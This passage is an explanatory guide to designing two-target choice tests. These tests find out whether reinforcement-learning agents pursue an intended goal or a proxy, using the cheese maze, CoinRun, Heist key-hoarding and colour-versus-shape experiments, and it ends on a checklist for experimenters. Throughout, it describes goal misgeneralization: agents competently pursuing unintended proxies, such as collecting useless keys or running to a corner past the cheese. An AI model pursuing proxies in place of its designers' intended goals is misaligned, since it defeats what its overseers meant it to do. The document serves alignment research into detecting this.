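# Two-target choice tests: offering an agent the intended goal and its proxy at once

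## What a two-target choice test is, shown on the cheese maze

A two-target choice test is an experiment to find out which of two things a trained artificial agent learned to pursue. The two things always came together during training, so nobody can tell from the agent's good performance which one it was after. The experimenter puts them in different places, both within the agent's reach, and notes which one it goes to. The best-known example uses a mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese.

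The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program is called the agent. It acts in episodes, each a single run from a starting position to an end, and at every step it receives an observation and takes an action. The designer attaches a reward, which is a number, to some event in the environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is a neural network.

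The intended goal is what the designer wanted the agent to pursue, which in the maze is reaching the cheese. A proxy is something that coincided with the intended goal in training but may not coincide with it at test. If the cheese was in the top-right corner of every training maze, then "go to the top-right corner" is a proxy, because it earned the same reward as "go to the cheese" on the same occasions.

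Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, while its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, or a "desire" for anything. It excludes an agent that got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers flipped its observations upside down, because that agent had lost its skill. In the cheese maze, a mouse shows goal misgeneralization if it navigates skilfully to an empty corner when it could have reached the cheese, but not if it bumps into walls, which is a capability problem.

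### The maze and its fifteen networks

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, suggested the cheese experiment in a 2019 forum post, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) carried it out in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A 2022 revision, with Lauro Langosco as first author, replaced the term "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralization". Later papers cite the work under Langosco's name.

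The cheese maze is adapted from Procgen, a benchmark of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Here, each level is a single maze with its own walls, start square and cheese. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which joins squares one pair at a time and skips any join that would close a loop. As a result, there is exactly one route without backtracking between any two open squares.

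*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the inner workings of one of the trained networks, describes the setup. The game grid is 25×25 squares. Some mazes are smaller and surrounded by padding, so the position of the maze's top-right corner in the image varies. The network receives the whole maze as a single 64×64-pixel colour image. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, right, down or left, or do nothing. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode.

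The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so its action probabilities at each step depend only on the current image. Koch and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that runs the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps and took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. Such networks are small by current standards, which is useful because a laboratory can train many of them and vary one thing at a time.

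The original team trained fifteen networks, one for each whole number *n* from 1 to 15, on mazes with the cheese on a random free square of the top-right *n*×*n* block. The cheese was always in the corner square when *n* was 1, but when *n* was 15 it could be on any free square in a block covering more than a third of the full grid. An experimenter can compare the networks to see how the outcome changes as the region grows and the cheese coincides less closely with the corner.

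### Moving the cheese

The first finding concerns the perfect coincidence. Koch and colleagues took an agent that had only ever met cheese in the top-right corner and ran it in the ordinary Procgen maze, where the cheese lies at a random spot. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. (Their running text at this point has "lower right corner", evidently a slip: the training set-up and the caption to their illustration both have the top right.)

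This test has two targets, even though the experimenters moved only the cheese. Every maze already has a corner, so they didn't have to add a second object. The corner stayed open and reachable when they moved the cheese, and the agent could go to either one within the same episode. To test the agent on only one target, an experimenter would have to take out the cheese or make the corner unavailable, for example by walling it off.

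Touching the cheese ends the episode, but reaching the corner has no effect, so a mouse can visit the corner and still run into the cheese later. A record of only whether the mouse reached the cheese would not show this detour, so the order of arrival matters.

Koch and colleagues conjecture that training favors the policy of heading for the corner because always moving up and to the right is a simple pattern of actions. If that is correct, calling the corner the agent's goal slightly overstates what it learned. A habit of moving up and right would usually take the mouse to the same place as a goal of reaching the corner, so a choice between corner and cheese does not distinguish them. The result shows only that, for this agent in these mazes, the position that used to go with the reward influenced behavior more than the object that used to go with it.

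The result also can't be generalized to all fifteen networks. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the network with *n* = 5, which went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and to neither in a few. An earlier forum post from the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), describes a maze in which the mouse stood three squares north of the cheese but still went to the top-right corner. The same network took the cheese in other mazes. A single episode, or even a handful of striking videos, is therefore poor evidence about such an agent.

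### The decision square

A maze can have the cheese outside the top-right corner and still not make the agent choose between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Because these mazes have no loops, the two paths share a first stretch from the start square and never rejoin once they split, so a maze has at most one decision square.

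Consider a small maze of 11×11 squares. From the start at the bottom left a corridor runs four squares to the right and four squares up, and there it forks. The left branch goes four squares left and four up, and ends at the cheese. The right branch goes six squares right and six up, and ends in the top-right corner. The first eight moves tell the experimenter nothing about the agent's target, because a mouse bound for the cheese and a mouse bound for the corner would make the same ones. The fork is the decision square. A step to the left there leads towards the cheese, now eight steps away, and a step to the right leads towards the corner, twelve steps away. (That the cheese is nearer might itself sway the choice, which is a reason to plan the distances with care.)

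If the walls stay the same but the cheese is moved to the bend in the right branch, where the corridor turns upward, the mouse turns right at the fork, reaches the bend after fourteen steps, and touches the cheese. The episode ends and is logged as a success. A mouse heading for the corner would produce the same log as one heading for the cheese, because the only way to the corner leads over the cheese. The two paths no longer split at the fork, so the maze has no decision square. Conversely, if the corner is not a dead end, the cheese may lie beyond it, and then the mouse passes through the corner on its way to the cheese.

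Such mazes are common enough to distort a result. For each of the fifteen networks, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran one episode in each. They then excluded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, where the *n* = 5 network had always found it in training and where it is probably only a few steps from the fork. That left 5,239 episodes, just over half. The agent reached the cheese at some point in 71.4% of these. This is much higher than the first finding would suggest, but that finding came from an agent trained with the cheese always in the corner itself. A regression on a few distances in the maze predicts which way the *n* = 5 network goes better than chance guesses based on the overall rate, so its choice is not random from maze to maze.

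In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define which levels put the two goals in conflict in a way that also works where there are no corridors or forks to inspect. They rebuilt the cheese maze on a 15×15 grid, with the top-left corner as the proxy. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later rewards counting for less. A level is distinguishing by a margin *C* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than *C*.

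A maze with a decision square meets the second definition if the margin is small enough. A mouse can be optimal for the corner by taking the shortest path there and staying put, in which case it never collects the cheese reward. The definition deliberately covers only whether an agent pursuing the proxy can lose reward on the intended goal, not the reverse, because the authors want to know whether training on the level would discourage the proxy.

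A designer still has a reason to run a two-target test when the goal and its proxy coincide in most training levels but not all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in the corner maze with the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the mix consisted of levels with the cheese away from the corner.

### The steps of a test

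Neither target has to be a place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and afterwards offered them two objects at a time. One object might have the old colour and the other the old shape, or neither object might have either feature. With 298 agents, their study is far larger than the first cheese experiment, and it shows the whole procedure.

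1. Choose the targets. One should stand for the intended goal and the other for a proxy that went with it in training, and the agent must be able to perceive and reach both. Brown and Young used 24 objects, made from four colours and six shapes, and tested all 276 possible pairs.

2. Lay out the levels so that the two goals call for different actions. In a maze without loops this means keeping the levels that have a decision square, and seeing to it that one target is not always the nearer or the better placed.

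3. Run the trained policy, without further training, for many episodes. A policy gives probabilities and not fixed moves, so it can take different routes through the same maze on different runs. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects.

4. Score each episode by the target that the agent reaches first, and keep a separate count of the episodes in which it reaches neither. In their mazes an episode counted as "neither" if 200 steps went by without contact. The share of scored episodes in which the agent takes a given target first is the choice rate for that target.

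5. Model the choices. A bare choice rate is an average over easy and hard cases, whereas a statistical model can estimate how the choice shifts with distance, or assign each object a score that predicts how it will fare against the others.

6. Repeat the test with other pairs of targets, with agents trained from other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run), and with other mixes of training levels.

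7. Interpret the pattern. A run of trips to the corner might come from a goal of reaching the corner, from a habit of moving up and right, or from several influences whose balance changes with the maze, and these predict different behaviour in the next maze.

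## Deciding whether one target at a time would do

A single-target test is easier to set up than a two-target test. The experimenter leaves only the cheese or only the corner within reach, runs the policy, and counts how often the mouse gets there. That count shows whether the mouse can find the target and will go to it, which is sometimes enough. A two-target test is needed to show which target the mouse would choose over the other, but if the mouse doesn't go to the cheese, that result alone doesn't show whether it preferred the corner or never noticed the cheese.

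### Four conditions

The remedy is to run the same policy in four conditions, preferably with the same walls and start squares. In the goal-only condition, the maze contains cheese but the mouse can't reach the corner. In the proxy-only condition, the mouse can reach the corner but there is no cheese. The third condition offers both targets and is the two-target test. The fourth offers neither, and the experimenter records how often the mouse happens to cross the squares where the targets would have been.

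Running the agent in empty mazes supplies the baseline. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the revised version of the first cheese study, calculates such a baseline for CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps from the left of a level towards a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training but could be anywhere at test. The baseline was the rate at which a policy that ignores the coin would miss it. The trained agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often than that, which suggests that the coin attracted them to some degree, though agents that died on the way would also lower the count.

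A baseline also helps clarify what counts as "low reward". Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward at test while its behaviour looks more like a goal-directed agent's than an undirected one's. They define goal-directedness formally but not "low reward", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. A mouse earns low reward in a fairly clear sense if it collects the cheese no more often than it would cross the same square in an empty maze.

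In the table, "baseline" means a rate no higher than the one in the condition with neither target.

| Goal alone | Proxy alone | Both present | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mostly the goal | The agent can reach either target and ranks the intended goal above the proxy. |
| High | High | Mostly the proxy | The agent can reach the intended goal and passes it up for the proxy, which is goal misgeneralization. |
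| High | High | Often neither | The targets interfere with each other; the agent may waver between them. |
| High | Baseline | Mostly the goal | The proxy has no pull of its own in these levels. |
| Baseline | High | Mostly the proxy | The agent pursues the proxy, but it may be unable to find or recognise the goal, so there is no ranking to report. |
| Middling | High | The goal, but less often than when alone | Preference and missed targets may both play a part; the choice rate needs correcting. |
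| Baseline | Baseline | Mostly neither | The agent has lost its skill, or it cannot perceive the targets. |

Experimenters are most likely to skip the goal-alone condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks before they called their agents' low scores misgeneralization. The agents scored well when the cheese was in the corner, and when it was elsewhere, the agents that missed it still reached the corner. These results rule out a general loss of skill. But an agent that could not recognise cheese at all would pass both checks by going to the corner every time.

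Failing the goal-alone test doesn't quite prove that an agent can't pursue the goal, either. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. To apply that standard, an experimenter whose mouse ignores cheese on its own should briefly train a copy of the mouse on cheese-only mazes. If the copy learns much faster than a fresh network, the original already had most of the skill.

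### Two agents that look alike until both targets are present

Agents A and B are hypothetical. Each reaches the cheese in 98% of runs when the cheese is the only target, and the corner in 97% when the corner is the only target. These figures do not distinguish the two agents. With both targets in the maze, A takes the cheese first in 90% of runs and B in 15%. Nearly all the other runs end at the corner.

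Failure to notice the cheese can't explain B's result. Suppose B hardly ever touches cheese by luck and notices it as often with the corner open as with the corner closed. Then it notices the cheese in at least 98% of runs. It takes the cheese in 15%, so in at least 83% of runs it passes up cheese it has noticed. The single-target tests couldn't reveal this because both agents scored close to the maximum on both, but they are still necessary because they provide the 98% figure.

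Behaviour analysts have found the same pattern in people. In the experiments described in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, participants first chose between pairs of social interactions, and their choices sorted the interactions into more and less preferred. Both kinds then worked as rewards for a simple response, but the less preferred kind worked less well when the preferred kind was available at the same time. According to the study, a paired test alone can therefore be misleading, because an option that loses to a better one may still be quite effective by itself.

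### Correcting for targets the agent did not notice

Agent C, also invented, is harder to read. It reaches the cheese in 40% of runs when the cheese is alone, and takes it in 30% when the corner is open too. Taken at face value, 30% looks like a preference for the corner. But C misses the cheese in most runs even when it has nowhere else to go. If every one of those misses is a failure to notice, C notices the cheese in 40% of runs, and the rate at which it chooses cheese that it has noticed is

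0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

On this reading C prefers the cheese three times out of four.

The reasoning comes from economics, where a shopper may leave a product on the shelf without having seen it. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a chooser who considers each option with a fixed, unobserved probability and then takes the highest-ranked option it considered. They prove that an observer can recover both the ranking and the probabilities from choices across varying sets of options. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Random Attention Model* that some such assumption about attention is necessary, because without one, anyone could explain any choice by supposing that the chooser only ever considers one option at a time, in which case the choices reveal no preference.

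The figure of 75% rests on several assumptions, and C's results could look quite different without them.

The 75% figure is right only if C notices the cheese equally often whether or not the corner is open. If an open corner draws C's attention away from the cheese, C notices it in fewer than 40% of the two-target runs, and 75% is too low.

It also assumes that C always notices the corner. Suppose instead that C notices the corner with probability *q*, independently of the cheese, and that when it notices both it takes the cheese with probability *r*. C then takes the cheese whenever it notices only the cheese, and in a share *r* of the runs in which it notices both, so

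0.30 = 0.40 × [(1 − *q*) + *qr*], which gives *r* = 1 − 0.25/*q*.

If C reaches the lone corner in 97% of runs, *q* is about 0.97 and *r* is 74%, almost unchanged. If *q* is 0.5, *r* drops to 50%, which means C has no preference. The correction therefore needs both the goal-alone and proxy-alone conditions.

The assumption most likely to fail is that C misses the cheese because it doesn't notice it. C might instead see the cheese every time but get lost in 60% of the runs in which it heads there. The arithmetic still gives 75%, but this is now the share of runs in which C sets out for the cheese. If C overlooks the cheese, it goes to the corner instead, and the two-target runs split into about 30% cheese and 70% corner. If C gets lost, they split into about 30% cheese, 25% corner and 45% neither. The number of "neither" episodes can therefore distinguish the two explanations. C might also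 notice the cheese every time but not be much drawn to it, even with nothing else on offer. In that case there are no misses to correct for, and the choice rate stays at 30%.

C can't have one fixed ranking, as Manzini and Mariotti's chooser does. If C always ranked the cheese above the corner, it would still take the cheese in 40% of runs after the corner was opened. If it always ranked the corner higher and noticed the corner in 97% of runs, its cheese rate would fall to about 1%. The observed rate is 30%, so C's ranking must vary from run to run or from maze to maze, and the 75% is an average over cases that may differ widely.

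Dividing one uncertain rate by another also makes the result noisy. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval around C's 75% is nearly useless, extending from about 51% to over 100%. With 1,000 runs in each, it narrows to between 66% and 85%.

The cheese should lie on the same squares in both conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. They found positions, which they call blind spots, where an agent did badly although it did well elsewhere. If C's 40% is an average over squares where it always finds the cheese and squares where it never does, using different squares in the two-target test would make the division unreliable. The mazes had a corner as well as cheese, so an agent may overlook cheese in the blind spots, or it may see the cheese and go to the corner anyway. Running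 the 122 mazes again with the corner closed would help to show which.

### When a single-target test is enough

If the mouse doesn't go to the cheese when the cheese is the only target, the policy has a problem with the intended goal, whatever it does about the corner. The experimenter can stop there, because there would be no two goals to rank in a two-target test. A single-target test is also enough when the question concerns only one target, such as whether an agent ever picks up an object it should leave alone.

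Single-target tests are also fewer in number, which is a reason to run them first even when a two-target test will follow. Brown and Young's 24 objects make 276 pairs but need only 24 single-object tests. If the agents never found four of the objects, dropping those four would leave 190 pairs.

A strong preference may show without a direct choice if the experimenter measures speed as well as success. In *Divergence in cuticular wax profiles generates partial behavioural isolation*, a study of leaf beetles, the researchers put a male in a dish with a single long-winged or short-winged female and timed how long he took to mate, for up to three hours. They note that when populations are already well isolated in their breeding, preferences can appear in such no-choice tests as well as in two-choice tests. In a maze, the equivalent measure is the number of steps the mouse takes beyond the shortest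 path. But agents A and B might well walk straight to any lone target, in which case their step counts would look alike too.

### Crossing the coin with the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues properly crossed goal and proxy in CoinRun, but they measured the network's predictions instead of its behaviour. A network trained with PPO has two outputs, the policy (also called the actor) and the critic. The critic predicts from the current image how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. An experimenter can give the critic any image and read its prediction without running an episode.

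The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, covering four conditions: the end of a level with a coin in view, the end without one, a coin elsewhere, and neither. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the researchers had compared only the usual training scene, with the coin at the end, to an empty stretch of level, they could not have told whether the coin or the end of the level raised the prediction.

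The result is ambiguous in the same way as when a mouse leaves the cheese alone. The critic would give the same flat predictions whether it couldn't detect a coin away from the end wall or detected the coin and predicted no reward from it. The researchers also traced which pixels most affected the predictions. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they say the coin may have had some influence.

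### When the proxy cannot be removed

Every level has an end, and "right" is a direction in all of them, so nobody can remove these proxies the way they can remove a piece of cheese. The critic experiment avoided this problem by comparing images near the end with images far from it. Another way is to change the level so that two versions of the proxy lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, whereas an agent that just moves right should pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the critic's prediction was typically highest just to the left of the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies, so testing the critic can't replace testing what the agent does.

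When the proxy is a corner, the goal-alone condition is the harder one to set up, because in the original mazes someone has to wall the corner off. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate their mazes by making each square a wall with a probability of 25%, so some mazes seal off the corner by chance while leaving a path to the cheese. Selecting those mazes would give a set of goal-alone levels. In another of their environments the proxy is a dish, which an experimenter can simply leave out.

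The mouse can still see a sealed corner, however. If it has a habit of moving up and right, it may press against the new wall until time runs out, and the log will show only that it failed to reach the cheese. An experimenter who counts that as a failure to notice the cheese would mistake a pull towards the corner for evidence that the mouse prefers cheese, and so should check where the failed runs ended before applying any correction. The experimenter could instead start the mouse in the corner, some way from the cheese. If it goes to the cheese, it can find the cheese and will approach it. If it stays, it may be drawn to the corner, or the unfamiliar start may have confused it. Starting it from other unfamiliar squares would help to tell which.

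## Choosing the two targets and checking that the agent can see and reach both

The choice of targets limits which control conditions are possible and what a result can mean. An experimenter can remove the cheese from a maze, for example, but not a corner. One is an object and the other a place, and they are not equally easy to see. The network may miss the cheese because it is a small patch of pixels, whereas the outline of the maze always shows where the corner is.

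When both targets are objects, the experimenter can place them at random so that position favours neither, and can remove, recolour or swap them. In the "cheese on a dish" mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese and the dish shared a square in most training levels but were in different squares at test, and touching either one ended the episode. The intended goal is still present at test in its original form.

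That is not so when the test splits the features of one training object between two new ones. Suppose an agent learned to reach yellow lines and now has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If it takes the gem, it has misgeneralized if the designer meant "lines", but not if the designer meant "yellow things". The training reward fits both goals, so the designer has to decide which one is intended before the test.

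A pair can also consist of an end and a means to it, such as chests and the keys that open them.

### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built this test from Heist, another Procgen game. The agent picks up keys in a maze, and when it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used more uneven numbers, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels.

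When keys are scarce, every key can open a chest, so "collect keys" is a good proxy for "open chests". In the original version, half the keys at test were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

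Most key-collecting doesn't show that an agent has keys as a goal, because an agent that pursues only chests must collect keys too. It may also collect several keys before it opens a chest. For example, a straight corridor might have two keys 5 and 7 steps to the right of the start and two chests 10 and 11 steps to the left. An agent opens the chests at steps 20 and 55 if it fetches one key at a time, and at steps 24 and 25 if it takes both keys first. With the discount factor of 0.999 that both teams used, taking both keys first has the higher return, 1.954 against 1.929. An observer who saw the agent continue past the first key to get the second might conclude that it was hoarding keys, even though this is the better plan for an agent that values only chests.

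Keys that can't open anything are the informative ones, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated holding more than three keys, in levels with three chests, as a sign that the agent was putting too much weight on keys. This measure overcounts a little, because picking up a surplus key on the shortest path to a chest takes no extra steps. A cleaner version would start the agent with one key and put the only chest down one branch and a spare key down the other, so that an agent pursuing only chests would have no reason to take the branch with the key.

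Even a detour for a spare key would have two possible explanations. The agent may pursue keys whether or not they lead to chests, or it may have learned that another key lets it open another chest, which was true in training but is now false.

Shah and colleagues studied a similar pair with a better comparison. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having. The researchers then ran it for 200 steps, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, which had experienced periods without monsters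 in training, picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

Those comparison agents show how many shields an agent touches when it has no use for them, so accidental contact can't explain the excess. The short-episode agent also collected apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal between "shields only while there are monsters" and "shields always".

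### The yellow gem and the red line

The best-known test with two objects is also from Langosco and colleagues. They replaced the cheese in the Procgen maze with a yellow diagonal line at a random position and trained an agent to reach it. At test, the line was gone and each maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random positions. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem. Leaving out the levels in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem, it took the gem 89% of the time (*n* = 102). The researchers concluded that it had generalized by colour and not by shape. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues swap the two shapes when they retell this experiment.)

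That conclusion assumes that the agent could see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce the result with the original code and found that the agent often could not see both. The game draws each level at 512×512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64×64 before the network receives it. Each maze square ends up two or three pixels wide, and a thin object can disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When they remained visible, they were between one and four coloured pixels.

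The gem was also drawn in a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. The disappearing lines might help to explain the 89%, but these two flaws don't, because if anything they would have steered a colour-following agent away from the gem and towards the line.

### What 89% means when targets disappear

A simple model gives an estimate of the effect of the missing objects. In the model, the line is visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, independently of each other. When only one object is visible, the agent takes it. When neither is visible, the agent searches and is equally likely to find either one first. The table gives the share of runs in which each of three hypothetical agents would take the gem.

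| Visible in the level | Share of levels | Indifferent agent | Agent that always prefers the gem | Agent that does not respond to red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All levels | 100% | 65% | 85% | 90% |

An agent with no preference would therefore take the gem in 65% of runs, not 50%. If the original team had observed 65% in 102 runs, the 95% interval would have been about 55% to 73%. That interval excludes 50%, so the result would have looked like a statistically sound preference for gems, even though it came entirely from shrinking the image.

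They observed 89%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 94%. This rules out the indifferent agent but is consistent with the one that always prefers the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result "relatively weak" because the agent could not see the red line half the time. On this model, the evidence against indifference is still strong, but the size of the preference is harder to infer from the raw rate. An agent that always preferred the line would still take the gem in 45% of runs, and one that always preferred the gem would take it in only 85%.

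The 65% holds whether or not the two objects disappear independently, because it equals 50% plus half the difference between their visibility rates. For an indifferent agent to reach 82%, the gem would have to be visible 64 percentage points more often than the line, and the gap in the sample of 100 levels was about 30 points. The 85% is more sensitive to the independence assumption and could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often both objects disappear together.

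The last column is harder to interpret. An agent that ignores red lines because it never learned to treat them as targets would take the gem in 90% of runs. The observed 89% fits that agent as well as it fits one that recognises both objects and prefers the gem. Running the agent in mazes with a red line but no gem would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Levels with one object in the way

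Langosco and colleagues had good reason to leave out levels where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The mazes have no loops, so an agent heading for the gem would have had to touch the line first. But they don't mention leaving out levels where the gem blocked the way to the line. In those levels, any agent that reaches either object touches the gem first, whichever one it is heading for.

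If the gem was in the way in a share *g* of the remaining levels, the model's predicted rate rises from 65% to 65% + 35% × *g* for an indifferent agent, and from 85% to 85% + 15% × *g* for an agent that always prefers the gem. With an illustrative *g* of 20%, the rates are 72% and 88%. The one-sided exclusion therefore makes indifference look more like a preference for the gem, and brings the prediction for a real preference closer to the observed 89%.

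The exclusion probably inflated the figure without creating the preference. For an indifferent agent to reach 82%, the gem would need to be in the way in nearly half the remaining levels, or about a third of all levels before the exclusion. Since both objects were placed at random, the average route to the line would then have to cover about a third of the free squares in the maze. This is possible in the smallest mazes, which were 3×3, but the sizes went up to 25×25, where such a route would be very long. Dropping the levels with either object in the way would have avoided the problem but left fewer runs.

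### The rebuilt maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the environment instead of correcting the numbers. They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours, with each of the red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off, so a yellow gem and a yellow line are exactly the same yellow. They fixed the maze at 5×5 squares and removed the padding around it, which makes each square almost 13 pixels a side and the shapes clear in the shrunken image. They also rewrote the maze generator to leave no dead ends, so an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. It may still touch the wrong one by accident, which happened about 20% of the time in a control test. They made either object end the episode, so the log records which one the agent touched first.

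With these changes, a training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent the researchers trained on a yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as did most of the next 100 agents, so the disappearing lines did not cause the preference. The researchers attribute it mainly to the colour channel each agent learned to use to detect its target.

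The preference for colour doesn't hold everywhere. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, with crosses the most influential feature and black the least. Their 8×8 mazes filled images of 128×128 pixels, so each object had far more pixels than in the original gem test. The sharper image may not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different objects and training levels. In the 5×5 maze, most agents still went by colour when the line was red, even though the shapes were clear. Experimenters who pit colour against shape should expect the outcome to depend on how the objects look in their environment.

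How prominent a target was in training also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a stack of grids, called channels, instead of a picture. Each channel marks the squares that hold one kind of thing, so nothing can vanish from the observation. The cheese had one channel, but the researchers gave the dish six identical ones to encourage the agents to rely on it. When they cut the dish back to one channel, agents trained by the standard method became much less prone to pursue it. A finding that agents prefer dishes to cheese would therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose to format the input.

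### Checking sight and reach

The simplest way to check visibility, which doesn't require an agent, is to render each level with and without the object at the resolution the network receives. If the two images are identical, no policy can respond to the object, so the level can't serve as a two-target test. Based on the figures above, this check would have kept about 40% of the levels in the original gem test, or about 41 of the 102 runs, but an indifferent agent would then have scored 50%.

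The network may not use a difference that is visible in the pixels, so the agent's behaviour has to be checked too. In a small maze, counting arrivals is not enough. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave their agents 500 steps, and even an agent moving at random usually bumped into an object within that time. It needed 96 steps on average, whereas a trained agent needed 4, so the number of steps is better evidence that the agent has seen the object. It isn't proof, because a few agents averaged 38 steps in mazes where both objects were invisible, black on a black background. They had evidently learned an efficient way to search. A trained agent should therefore be compared with the same agent when the object is hidden, rather than with an agent moving at random.

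Whether the agent can reach both targets is easier to check, because a computer can calculate the shortest path, but experimenters have to remember to do it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not require their generator to leave a path to the cheese. The mouse could not reach the cheese in about 7% of levels where it was placed at random, and in about 18% of levels where it was in the corner. In their test levels, the generator also puts a wall on the corner square itself 25% of the time. These figures suggest that the mouse could not reach the corner in nearly four out of ten test levels. This didn't matter in their study, which measured how much cheese the agents collected. In a two-target test, those levels would offer only one target, and each trip to the cheese would wrongly count as a choice against the corner.

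If touching either target ends the episode, the path calculation for one target must treat the other as a wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this when calculating the best possible return in the dish mazes, where a dish in a narrow passage can cut the mouse off from the cheese.

### A proxy with more than one reading

Even when the agent can see and reach both targets, the experimenter may have described the proxy incorrectly. Langosco and colleagues compared two possible descriptions in CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall", by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times, which favours "move right".

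If the agent had even a 3% chance of stopping at the wall in each case, and the cases were independent, the probability of seeing no stops in 114 cases would be about 3%. The result doesn't distinguish "move right" from "go as far right as the level allows", because both would take the agent through the wall. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need levels where the path to the far right starts by going left.

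The same trick would help with the cheese maze, where the agent may have learned either to go to the top-right corner or just to move up and right. If the route to the corner starts downwards or to the left, an agent that navigates to the corner should follow it, while one that habitually moves up and right should run into a dead end.

### A checklist

1. Write down the intended goal and the proxy before running anything, and state which choice would count as misgeneralization. If the targets share out the features of one training object, say which feature was the intended one.
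2. List the other descriptions that fit the proxy equally well in training, such as a direction, a landmark or a place. Build some levels in which they call for different actions.
3. If one target is a means to the other, count only the items that can no longer serve that end and that cost the agent extra steps.
4. Compare the test objects with the training object pixel by pixel, in the form in which the network receives them, and correct stray differences in colour or size.
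5. Render every level with and without each target, and drop the levels where the image doesn't change.
6. Calculate a path to each target that avoids the other one and fits within the step limit. If either path is missing, drop the level, whichever target is the one in the way.
7. Run the agent with each target alone, and compare its step counts with its own step counts when the target is hidden.
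8. Work out how often an indifferent agent would take each target in the levels that remain, and compare the observed choice rate with that figure instead of assuming 50%.

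## Laying out test levels so that position and distance do not decide the choice

An agent that can see and reach both targets may still choose between them for reasons unrelated to what they are. It may take whichever is nearer, or whichever lies to the right. The choice rate mixes such influences with the preference the experimenter wants to measure. Running more episodes on the same levels doesn't separate them, so the experimenter has to do it through the layout.

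### How a layout can decide the choice

In an example with mazes of 11×11 squares, each square has two coordinates, counted right and up from the bottom left. The mouse starts at (0, 0), and the top-right corner is (10, 10).

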